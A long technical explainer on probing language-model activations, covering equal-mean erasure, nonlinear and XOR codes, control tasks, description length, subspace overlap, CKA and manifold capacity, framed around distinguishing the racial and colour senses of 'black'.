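*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves a general result that covers the square and the ring. If the class means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction can. Loss is the penalty for wrong or poorly calibrated predictions, which training tries to minimise. The result holds for any convex loss, including least squares and the loss used in logistic regression.

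The proof replaces every activation with the mean of its class. With a convex loss, the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty at the average score, so this replacement can't increase any probe's loss. If the class means are equal, all the replacements are the same point, and a probe can only give that point one score, so a constant prediction does just as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse for logistic regression, that the class means must be equal if no weights improve on a constant.

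Accuracy and AUC are not convex losses, so equal means do not always prevent a line from separating the classes well. Suppose every colour sentence has the value 0 on some coordinate, nine race sentences in ten have the value 1, and the tenth has the value −9. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the sentences correctly if the classes are equally common, and the coordinate has an AUC of 0.9. Logistic regression still gives it a weight of zero, because the penalty for the one extreme sentence cancels the benefit from the other nine. Limiting the coordinate to values between −1 and 1 would move the race mean to 0.8 and let the same probe succeed.

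He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. A linear score can still rank the classes when their means are equal, but a fully fitted logistic probe gives every training example the same score, so its training AUC is exactly 0.5. Its held-out AUC can differ from 0.5. If the means coincide over a whole data set, any chance difference between them in the training part has the opposite direction in the test part, which can push the held-out AUC below chance.

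He and colleagues also show why separate probes for each word are worth trying. They used *LEACE* to equalise the means for one attribute in image representations, then looked for that attribute among images that shared a second one. In all four image models tested on photographs of faces, linear probes could still detect the supposedly erased attribute within these groups. In chest X-rays, probes could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. For race and colour, the two groups would be the "black" and "white" sentences.

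### Periodic number representations that a linear probe cannot read

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a linear probe failing despite visible structure. The paper studied embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before processing them, for the numbers 0 to 999. In every model examined, the embeddings contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appear as spikes in a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each interval.

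A model's representations of numbers can have a pattern that repeats every ten numbers even when a linear probe cannot read a number's last digit from them. Fu and colleagues tested linear probes on models trained on the same text, using a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probes scored 85 on a transformer, the usual design for language models. They stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older design, although its spike at ten, which marks the repeating pattern, was larger.

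Each class here contains the numbers that end in the same digit. The strength of the repeating pattern depends only on how far apart the classes' average embeddings are, not on the spread within each class. In the LSTM, this spread was so large along the relevant directions that the classes overlapped. When the researchers added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, the LSTM's score rose to 39.

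The problem appears in a constructed example where each number has the value 5 × (last digit) + B × (the number formed by the other digits), so 347 becomes 35 + 34B. If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and a linear classifier can separate the ten last digits. If B is above 45, the numbers line up in their usual order, with the last digits cycling from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten intervals, each containing a mixture of last digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%, even though the repeating pattern is as strong as when B is 0.03.

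Fu and colleagues conclude that periodic structure is necessary but not sufficient for linear readout. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that it is necessary needs a qualification, because in their proof they infer from equal class means that no linear probe can beat chance. In the skewed example above, the class means are equal but a threshold is right 95% of the time. The inference does hold for logistic regression fitted to the full data, which is the kind of probe they used.

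### A feature stored as distance from zero

The trained network in an interpretability puzzle has a nonlinear code much like the ring. The network is a small text classifier that detects eight properties, including whether a text mentions a colour, a food or a country. At one hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes for seven of the properties had AUCs of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scored 0.487, but a small neural network probe for countries scored 0.987.

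One attempt to solve the puzzle first tested simple explanations. No combination of two other properties predicted the country label better than chance, and assigning each text to the nearer class mean was right 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation predicted the label somewhat, with an AUC of 0.79. A quadratic probe, which uses squares and products of coordinates, reached 0.973 on the eight directions in which the activations varied most.

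The quadratic probe's weights pointed to a single direction, close to the one that marked food. Texts about food were on the positive side and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mentioned a country were close to zero, and the rest were far from it on either side. The squared position along the food direction predicted country mentions with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country mentions were almost independent in the data, so the probe was not exploiting a correlation between them.

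The puzzle shows that the gap can be as wide as 0.5, but its network is tiny and was chosen because it hides a feature. The puzzle's solver then trained a new network, penalising it whenever a linear classifier could detect countries. On this network, the linear AUC was 0.519 and the nonlinear AUC was 0.974. Training against a linear detector can therefore hide a feature from linear probes while leaving it detectable by nonlinear ones, and this could have happened with race if developers have tried to remove it from a model by the same method.

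### The debate over XOR features

In the square, one feature gives the word, another gives the direction of the shift, and their XOR gives the sense. A linear probe cannot read the XOR of two features from a plane that contains only those features. In a debate in early 2024, one AI alignment researcher argued that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when they have no obvious use for it. Another thought this absurd, ran experiments to disprove it, and found that it was true. This suggests that XOR is a less common reason for failed probes than one might expect from the square.

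The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated. Every statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could tell, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice:" or being negated. The researcher who ran the experiments saw no clear use for this combination. Another participant suggested that combining other features with negation might help the model capture the effect of "not", and the researcher called this hypothesis sensible.

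One proposed explanation was that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. In the square, this could lift the two race corners out of the plane. If race sentences sit at 0.2 on a third coordinate and colour sentences at −0.2, with a spread of 0.05, the class separation is 8 and an ordinary linear probe succeeds. The lift can be very small compared with the square. In LLaMA, the two separate features appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction.

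The result was weaker when another researcher tested different features in a different model, reaching over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. The debate also left open why models do this. Still, the result counts against assuming that the four corners will lie flat in a language model with thousands of coordinates. Opposite shifts could still cause a chance-level score, so researchers need to test for them directly.

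### Why training accuracy is worthless

Probe capacity is the number of arbitrary labellings that a probe could fit. Even a linear probe has a very large capacity. With 200 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, a perfect fit means solving 200 equations, one per sentence, with 4,096 weights and a constant. If the points are in general position (they have no special alignment), a solution exists for every possible labelling, so the probe can classify all 200 sentences correctly even if the labels are random.

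*Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) analyses random labels on points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. A flat boundary can almost always separate the two labels when the number of coordinates is clearly more than half the number of points. With 4,096 coordinates, the limit is therefore about 8,000 sentences rather than 4,097.

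Nonlinear probes can have many more weights than linear ones. For the same activations, a network with one layer of 100 hidden units has about 410,000 weights, and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million squares and products. Reducing the activations to eight directions first, as in the puzzle, leaves 36 squares and products, but it can discard the information about which sense of "black" is meant if that information accounts for little of the total variation.

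Held-out scores show when a probe has memorised individual sentences, but not always when it has memorised words, because a cue such as "ancestry" may appear in both training and test sentences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this kind of learning with a control task, which gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows their method for parts of speech. It assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the training, validation and test texts with these tags, so "walk" might become an adjective in every sentence.

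The labels in a control task are random, so the model cannot have learned them in its own training, and the probe has to learn them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is 5 percentage points, and most of its success could come from memorising each word's label.

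Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. On a harder task, identifying which words in a sentence depend on each other grammatically, the networks were more accurate. They could be made more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of limiting such probes, but it often did not make them more selective.

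The usual control, which gives each word a random label, does not suit the sense contrast because the only target words are "black" and "white". The two words get either different labels, in which case the probe only has to learn an easy and genuine distinction, or the same label. The control should instead assign random labels to whatever the probe might memorise, such as cue words. For example, "ancestry" and "raincoat" might both get label 1, and "surname" and "bicycle" label 2, in both the training and test sentences.

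*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to probes that predict whether patching in a particular activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.263 in the Qwen model and 0.284 in the LLaMA model.

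In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish factual answers from stereotyped ones and reported that probes with permuted labels averaged 0.494 to 0.498. This result is weak evidence about capacity, because shuffling labels sentence by sentence should give a chance-level held-out score whatever the probe's capacity. It is reassuring about the train-test split, but a control can reveal memorised words only if its labels stay consistent across the split. They also strengthened the regularisation penalty and found that the best layer stayed the same.

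### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution to a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unknown words. How well a probe does this may not predict how well it handles a task that depends on context.

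They also reject the preference for simple probes. If the question is how much information activations contain about a label, the best available probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. They propose comparing the activations with a version that has some information deliberately removed, such as one that identifies the word but not its context.

The sentence determines whether "black" refers to a race, so any activations from which one could reconstruct the sentence must contain the answer. A powerful enough probe could work it out even if the model never had. Limiting the probe's capacity changes the question from whether the answer is present to whether the model has made it easy to read, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

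*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify words make any mapping from words to labels easier to learn.

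High selectivity can mislead too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as evidence that the activations encode the property. But if the race and colour sentences came from different sources, a probe that detected only the source would also easily beat a random control.

### Description length and learning curves

A probe's accuracy after training does not show how much effort was needed to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

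In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. The first batch uses 1 bit per label, which treats the two possible labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a prediction made with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits if it is correct and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before each new batch.

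The table follows two imaginary probes through 400 race and colour labels.

| Sentences | Probe A, bits per label | Probe B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 51–100 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total bits | 165 | 230 |

Both probes end at the same level, but A finds the pattern sooner and needs 65 fewer bits. Without a probe, the labels would take 400 bits. Another version of the method sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a complicated probe shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its weights add. Voita and Titov used a network that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and report that description length gives sensible results without the tuning that selectivity requires.

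A learning curve presents similar information by plotting the held-out score against the number of training sentences. It is especially useful when a linear probe has failed. In the square, a linear probe stays at chance however many sentences it gets, while a network starts near chance and rises. If the linear curve is still rising at the largest sample, the probe may need more data. If both curves are flat, either the information is missing or both probes are too weak to find it.

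### Do nonlinear probes help with social attributes?

Hai and Li compared a linear probe with a kernel classifier and a small neural network in 72 settings. The settings combined six models, four attributes including race, and three marked shares (10%, 30% and 100%), with 300 sentences in each.

| Probe | Median change in AUC | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings with a detected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
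| Linear | – | – | 69 |
| Kernel classifier | −0.068 | 0 | 46 |
| Neural network | −0.015 | 4 | 53 |

The largest gain was 0.035, for religion. Three of the four gains were in BERT-base, where linear probes fell furthest below the theoretical maximum. Hai and Li conclude that, at this sample size, sampling error hurts nonlinear probes more than their extra flexibility helps them.

However, their design left nonlinear probes little room to improve on linear ones. In the fully marked sentences, linear probes were already close to perfect. In the others, random labels on unmarked sentences limited accuracy, and that limit applies to every classifier if those sentences lie midway between the groups. The experiment is good evidence about the drawbacks of flexible probes with 300 sentences, but weak evidence about the sense contrast, where a linear probe might fail for a geometric reason.

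Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, used more varied text. They trained linear probes and networks with one hidden layer to detect social groups, gender and dialect in eight data sets, using models from BERT to Llama. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a probe ranks true examples near the top. Its chance level is the share of true examples, so the scores are not comparable with Hai and Li's.

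The linear probes did better overall by a negligible 0.079 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated many results from the same data sets and models as independent. The networks did better on two data sets. On TwitterAAE, which labels tweets by dialect, their average advantage was 0.01 or less in five of the six model families with results. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled with the groups they mention, it reached 0.09.

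A network could outperform a linear probe on Jigsaw by learning the habits of its annotators. Schröder and colleagues tested this by applying the trained probes to other data sets, mainly using models on which networks had done well. The networks trained on Jigsaw kept an average advantage of about 0.04 to 0.07, which suggests that they had learned something general. Networks trained on another data set, SBIC, did worse than linear probes on most data sets, by up to 0.144.

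The two papers are compatible because flexibility hurts a probe trained on a few hundred sentences but can help one trained on many more, and Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC. Differences in labelling could also explain the contrast between Jigsaw and SBIC. Neither paper tests whether a probe can distinguish race from colour.

### What a gain from a nonlinear probe shows

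If a nonlinear probe reliably beats a linear one on held-out sentences, the activations contain information that the linear probe did not recover. Before concluding that the information is encoded nonlinearly, researchers should check whether the linear probe was poorly fitted. A few extreme values can make logistic regression fail, as in the skewed example, and so can unscaled coordinates or a badly chosen penalty. These problems could easily explain a gain of 0.035, but not so easily a jump from 0.487 to 0.987.

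A nonlinear probe's gain over a linear one doesn't show that the model itself has combined the information. In the Othello model, a nonlinear probe could identify black discs by combining whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it was, so it could succeed even if the model had no separate representation of black. A nonlinear probe for race and colour might likewise combine the target word with a cue that the model had stored separately.

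Running the same probe on the model's input embeddings, or on a copy of the model with random weights, shows how well the probe can identify the sense without the trained model's processing. If the probe scores 95% on both this control and the trained model's activations, its success is little evidence of what the model learned. If it scores near chance on the control and 95% on the trained model's activations, the model's processing has made the sense easier to recover. Testing whether the model then uses that information requires an intervention.

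A nonlinear probe's failure is harder to interpret than a linear probe's, since nonlinear probes missed many signals that linear probes detected in Hai and Li's tests. Researchers can check a nonlinear probe's sensitivity by adding the pattern they suspect to the activations. They shuffle the sense labels within each word, then shift the "black" activations one way for race and the opposite way for colour, and reverse the directions for "white". If a probe trained on 300 such sentences cannot detect a shift of realistic size, its failure on the real labels is not evidence against a nonlinear code.

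## Measuring separation and subspace overlap

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level for any probe, but geometric measures have no common chance level. When the labels are unrelated to the activations, some measures are near 0 and one can be near 1. The table gives typical values for 200 sentences, half labelled race and half colour, whose activations are random noise. Each activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1.

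| Measure | Question | Value for pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | How far apart are the average race and colour activations? | 9.05 |
| Cross-fitted squared separation | How far apart are they relative to the spread, once sampling error cancels? | 0 on average |
| Silhouette score | Are sentences closer to their own class than to the other? | 0 |
| Overlap of two ten-dimensional subspaces | Do two contrasts vary along the same directions? | 0.002 |
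| Linear CKA | Do two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities? | 0.95 |
| Manifold capacity | Can a flat boundary still separate the classes in a few random dimensions? | 0.02 |
| Encoding probe | How much of the variation in activations does the label explain? | 0% on held-out sentences |

### Distance between class means

Each coordinate of a class mean is the average of 100 noisy values, so its variance is 1/100, and the difference between two such means has a variance of 2/100. Over 4,096 coordinates, the expected squared distance is 81.92, which corresponds to a distance of about 9.05. If the true means were 4 apart, enough for a nearly perfect probe, the measured distance would rise only to about 9.90.

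Dividing the distance between class means by the spread within classes can hide a clear separation, because the spread usually differs between directions. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, and the spread within each class is 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The overall distance is 1.41 and the root-mean-square spread is about 7. Their ratio of 0.2 suggests that the classes overlap almost completely, even though the means differ by 10 times the spread on the second coordinate.

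Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by comparing the difference in each direction with the spread in that direction. Its square is

s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, s is 10. This is the class separation that determines the best possible AUC, Φ(s/√2).

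Sampling error inflates Mahalanobis distance too. *Representational models*, a paper on analysing brain recordings, explains that ordinary distances square the noise, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sentences into two halves, A and B, and calculating the difference between class means in each. The estimate of s² is then Δ_AᵀΣ_A⁻¹Δ_B. A real difference has the same direction in both halves, so it contributes a positive amount to the product, while independent errors are equally likely to contribute a positive or negative amount. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that the estimates therefore vary symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0, so about half of them are negative.

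Hai and Li tested both estimates on 300 simulated activations with 768 coordinates and a true separation of 0. The ordinary estimate was 3.24, close to the 3.20 expected from the noise calculation above. It would imply a best possible AUC of 0.989, even though the classes do not differ. The cross-fitted estimate was 0.50 rather than 0 because errors rarely cancel completely in one sample. This would still imply an AUC of 0.64, so a small cross-fitted separation needs a significance test.

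There are fewer sentences than coordinates, so the ordinary estimate of Σ has no inverse. Hai and Li therefore used shrinkage, which makes the estimate invertible by pulling the estimated variances towards a common value. Shrinkage can understate a separation along a direction with very little spread.

The two halves should not share templates or cue words. If "ancestry" and "bicycle" appear in both, the difference between those two words has the same direction in each half, and the calculation counts it as a difference between race and colour.

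Even an accurate estimate of separation applies only to the kind of sentences used to measure it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation between racial groups was 16.9 on Hai and Li's templates but 5.7 after a language model paraphrased them, probably because the more varied wording increased the spread within each group. The probe's AUC barely changed, from 1.000 to 0.990, because any separation above about 4 is enough for a nearly perfect score.

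### Silhouette scores

The silhouette score measures how well points form clusters. For each sentence, a is its average distance to the other sentences in its class, and b is its average distance to sentences in the other class. The sentence's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the overall score is the average over all sentences. Scores run from −1 to 1.

In many dimensions, the silhouette score can be close to zero even when a probe separates the classes easily. With unit noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, two sentences from the same class are typically 90.51 apart. If the class means are 4 apart, two sentences from different classes are typically 90.60 apart, so the score is only 0.001.

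The score can also be high when a linear probe fails. In the earlier example of race sentences in a ring around a tight cluster of colour sentences, the colour sentences score almost 1. The race sentences score about −0.21, because each is closer to the colour cluster than to most of the other race sentences. The overall score is 0.39, although the linear probe's AUC is 0.5. Averaging the scores separately for each class would reveal this pattern.

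A high score does not identify what the clusters represent. The clean clusters in the study of reasoning types, for example, reflected task format.

### Extracting a race subspace and a colour subspace

To compare how activations vary with race and with colour, researchers need a subspace for each. Pairs such as "a Black man" and "a white man" in the same template can supply the race subspace, and pairs such as "a black chair" and "a white chair" the colour subspace. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, describe a suitable method, which they apply to behaviours such as refusing a request. For each contrast:

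1. Subtract one activation from the other within each pair, which removes whatever the two sentences share.
2. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and subtract the average row from each.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most.
4. Keep the first k directions as the columns of a matrix, U for race and V for colour.

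For race and colour, step 2 can remove the direction of interest. Suppose the difference between the Black and white versions is (3, 1) in one template and (3, −1) in another. The average difference, (3, 0), is consistent across templates and distinguishes the groups. Step 2 subtracts it, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the "race subspace" becomes the vertical line, which contains only the disagreement between templates. Researchers can skip this step or add the average difference back as an extra direction.

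The race and colour pairs also both replace the word "black" with "white", so overlap between the subspaces could reflect only this change of word. Similarly, different kinds of refusal looked alike until Sharma and colleagues removed directions linked to the decision to comply or refuse. For race and colour, sentences about people with the surnames Black and White could supply the direction to remove. Removing it would also delete any race or colour information along the same direction, so researchers should report the overlap before and after.

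### Principal angles and overlap

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the race subspace and any direction in the colour subspace. The second is the smallest angle available among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The singular values of the matrix UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. Subspace overlap is the average squared cosine:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖²_F / min(k, k′).

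The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm of UᵀV, which is the sum of its squared entries, and k and k′ are the dimensions of the two subspaces. Sharma and colleagues use this definition, as does *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026).

For example, two planes that meet along a line at an angle of 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the overlap, which is the mean of the squared cosines, is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.75 for the same planes. Overlap values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

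### Why near-orthogonality is the default

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by k/d on average. For ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, this is about 0.002. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. A mean angle of 88 degrees between the race and colour subspaces would therefore be little evidence that the model keeps them apart, because unrelated subspaces would give almost the same result.

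Subspaces can also look orthogonal because they are poorly estimated. Suppose the same race direction is estimated from two sets of sentences, and each estimate is 60 degrees from the true direction. If the errors are independent, the two estimates are typically about 75.5 degrees apart, with an overlap of only 0.06. According to *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024), even similar subspaces can have large principal angles in many dimensions. Researchers should therefore extract the race subspace twice, from separate templates, and do the same for colour. If two estimates of the race subspace overlap by only 0.06, an overlap of 0.05 between race and colour is no evidence that they differ.

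Comparisons with other contrasts are also useful. Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) had Qwen2.5-14B process identical responses after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences were used to extract a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four topics. Subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the random baseline of 4/5,120. But writing-style subspaces extracted the same way overlapped even more across topics, at 0.801, so overlap far above the random baseline was not specific to personas. The combined persona and style subspaces overlapped by only 0.182, which is better evidence that persona differs from style. That is still over 100 times the random baseline for subspaces of that size, so the two are related.

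Critics have also disputed published claims that a language model represents hierarchical concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", with orthogonal directions. They repeated the analysis on Gemma-2B using emotions and found that joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, were also nearly orthogonal. So were categories of random objects, and the pattern remained when the critics replaced the model's trained output vectors with random ones.

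The original analysis applied whitening, which rescales the space so that vectors vary equally in every direction and tends to push them towards right angles. Even without whitening, the cosine between two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of 0. The criticism shows that the test would probably have found orthogonality whatever concepts the researchers chose, though the concepts may still have orthogonal directions.

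### When the variation lies in a few dimensions

Random directions drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions are a poor baseline if activations vary mostly in a few dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, two random ten-dimensional subspaces within them would have an expected overlap of 10/50 = 0.2. An observed overlap of 0.1 would be about 41 times the 4,096-dimensional baseline but only half the 50-dimensional one, so a researcher could report it as surprisingly high or surprisingly low depending on the baseline used.

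Sentences built from templates may vary in even fewer dimensions. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) estimated in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* that activations from a set of similar logic puzzles had about 10 dimensions.

A better baseline uses random subspaces drawn from the data's covariance, so that directions with more variation are more likely to appear. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*. In recordings from two monkeys, they compared the ten main directions of neural activity while a monkey prepared to reach with the ten main directions during the movement. The two subspaces were closer to orthogonal than the random ones, which is stronger evidence of separation than a small overlap alone. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables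 generalization across spatial position* uses 1,000 random subspaces drawn in this way.

Both studies use an alignment index instead of the overlap defined above. For race and colour, the index would be the race variance that the colour subspace captures, divided by the most that any subspace of the same dimension could capture. Suppose race activations have a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, while colour activations have a variance of 9 vertically and 1 in depth. The two planes share the vertical direction, so their overlap is 0.5. The index is 0.1 when it measures how much race variance the colour plane captures, and 0.9 when it measures how much colour variance the race plane captures. Researchers should report both values.

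### What orthogonal race and colour subspaces mean

If the race and colour subspaces are orthogonal, the difference between Black and white people has a different direction from the difference between black and white things. A probe may still fail to tell race sentences from colour sentences. Adding the same vector to every colour activation doesn't change the differences between colour activations, so the overlap between the subspaces stays the same, but it can raise a probe's accuracy from chance to 100%.

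The first row of the table describes the cross from the opening section. The other rows differ from it in the directions of variation, the distance between the class means, or both.

| Race sentences vary | Colour sentences vary | Distance between class means | Overlap | AUC of a sense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Up and down | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left to right | Up and down | 10, along a third axis | 0 | 1 |
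| Left to right | Left to right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left to right | Left to right | 10, along a third axis | 1 | 1 |

Speech models provide a parallel. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the model wav2vec2 represents the speaker's identity and the speech sound in orthogonal subspaces. This means that a probe can read one without interference from the other, even though every short stretch of speech has both a speaker and a sound.

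Activity in orthogonal subspaces can still be closely related. In the monkeys, a simple linear transformation linked activity in the preparation subspace to later activity in the movement subspace. Similarly, a model could represent race and colour in orthogonal subspaces, and one could still influence the other at a later layer.

### Representational similarity and CKA

In representational similarity analysis, researchers average the activations for each condition, such as each cue word, and measure the distance between every pair of conditions. They then compare these distances with the pattern a hypothesis predicts. For the sense contrast, cues for the same sense should be close together and cues for different senses far apart. A correlation near 0 between the measured and predicted distances means the hypothesis has no support.

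In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) describe this analysis as a generalisation of linear decoding. A linear decoder uses one projection of the activations, whereas the distances reflect every direction in which the conditions differ.

Ordinary distances between average activations can show a pattern even when the activations are only noise. Suppose each race cue appears in 10 sentences and each colour cue in 100, and the activations are independent noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The average activations would be about 9 apart for two colour cues, 21 for a race cue and a colour cue, and 29 for two race cues. The colour cues would seem to form a tight cluster with the race cues scattered around it, purely because of the sample sizes. Cross-fitted squared distances would average 0 for all three kinds of pair.

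Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which the colour study used to compare activations with human colour perception, also compares patterns of similarity. For two centred matrices X and Y, whose rows are activations for the same sentences, linear CKA is

‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

CKA can compare two layers or two models. It can compare race sentences with colour sentences only if each race sentence has a matching colour sentence. A high score would then mean that the two sets have a similar internal arrangement, though they could still be far apart.

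For two unrelated sets of noise with p coordinates and n sentences, linear CKA is about p/(n + p), which gives 0.95 for 200 sentences with 4,096 coordinates and 0.29 for 10,000 sentences. This bias may explain why scores in the colour study could rise when a comparison used fewer descriptions. Real activations vary mostly in fewer dimensions, so their baseline is usually lower, but it depends on the data. Researchers can estimate the baseline by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that they no longer match the right sentences, and recalculating the score.

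### Manifold capacity

A support vector machine uses every available dimension to find the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) call this a best-case test of separability, and they call manifold capacity an average-case test. To define capacity, they imagine projecting the activations onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension, so a higher capacity means that the classes stay separable in fewer dimensions.

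The two tests can give different results. Suppose the race and colour classes are 10 units apart along one direction, with unit noise in all 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe with enough data can find that direction and separate the classes almost perfectly. A random projection onto 50 dimensions keeps only a small part of that distance, so the separation typically falls to about 1.1.

Chun and colleagues found such a discrepancy in Ministral 3 8B, a language model that solved logic puzzles by writing out each step. They used capacity to measure how well the activations separated "true" from "false" for each intermediate result. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result, fell soon afterwards, and rose again when a later step depended on that result. Linear probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak, so a probe can be accurate even when capacity is low.

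Chun and colleagues prefer capacity partly because it doesn't require training a probe or splitting the sentences into training and test sets. However, it therefore describes only the sentences in the sample. In 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 200 randomly labelled points about half the time, so the capacity for random labels is 2/100 = 0.02. With only 20 points, it rises to 0.2. Researchers need to compare the capacity for the real labels with the capacity for shuffled labels at the same sample size.

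Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, makes a related distinction for two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. For most of the properties tested, a flat boundary could separate words with the property from words without it. But no linear formula returned exactly 1 for every word with a property and 0 for every other word. Quigley treats prediction for held-out words as a third question, because a boundary that separates a fixed list of words may not work on new ones.

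Capacity cannot detect the cross, the ring or the XOR square, because any flat boundary that separates the classes after a projection corresponds to one that separates them in the original space. When capacity is high but a linear probe scores near chance on new sentences, the likely causes are a small sample, a poorly fitted probe, or an error in one of the measurements.

### Predicting activations from features

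An encoding probe predicts a model's activations from known features of the text, whereas probes usually predict features from activations. Shen and colleagues use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They train the probe on all the features, then retrain it without one kind of feature and measure how much less of the variance in held-out activations it explains. The drop estimates what that kind of feature adds to the others.

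In standard wav2vec2, an ordinary linear probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance less than removing speech sounds did. In a version trained to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds in the top layers, although the sounds explained almost none of the variance there.

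In many dimensions, a linear probe can easily separate two classes well even when the class label explains little of the variance. For example, if the means of the race and colour classes are 4 apart, with unit noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, the best linear probe has an AUC of 0.998, but the label explains only about 0.1% of the variance.

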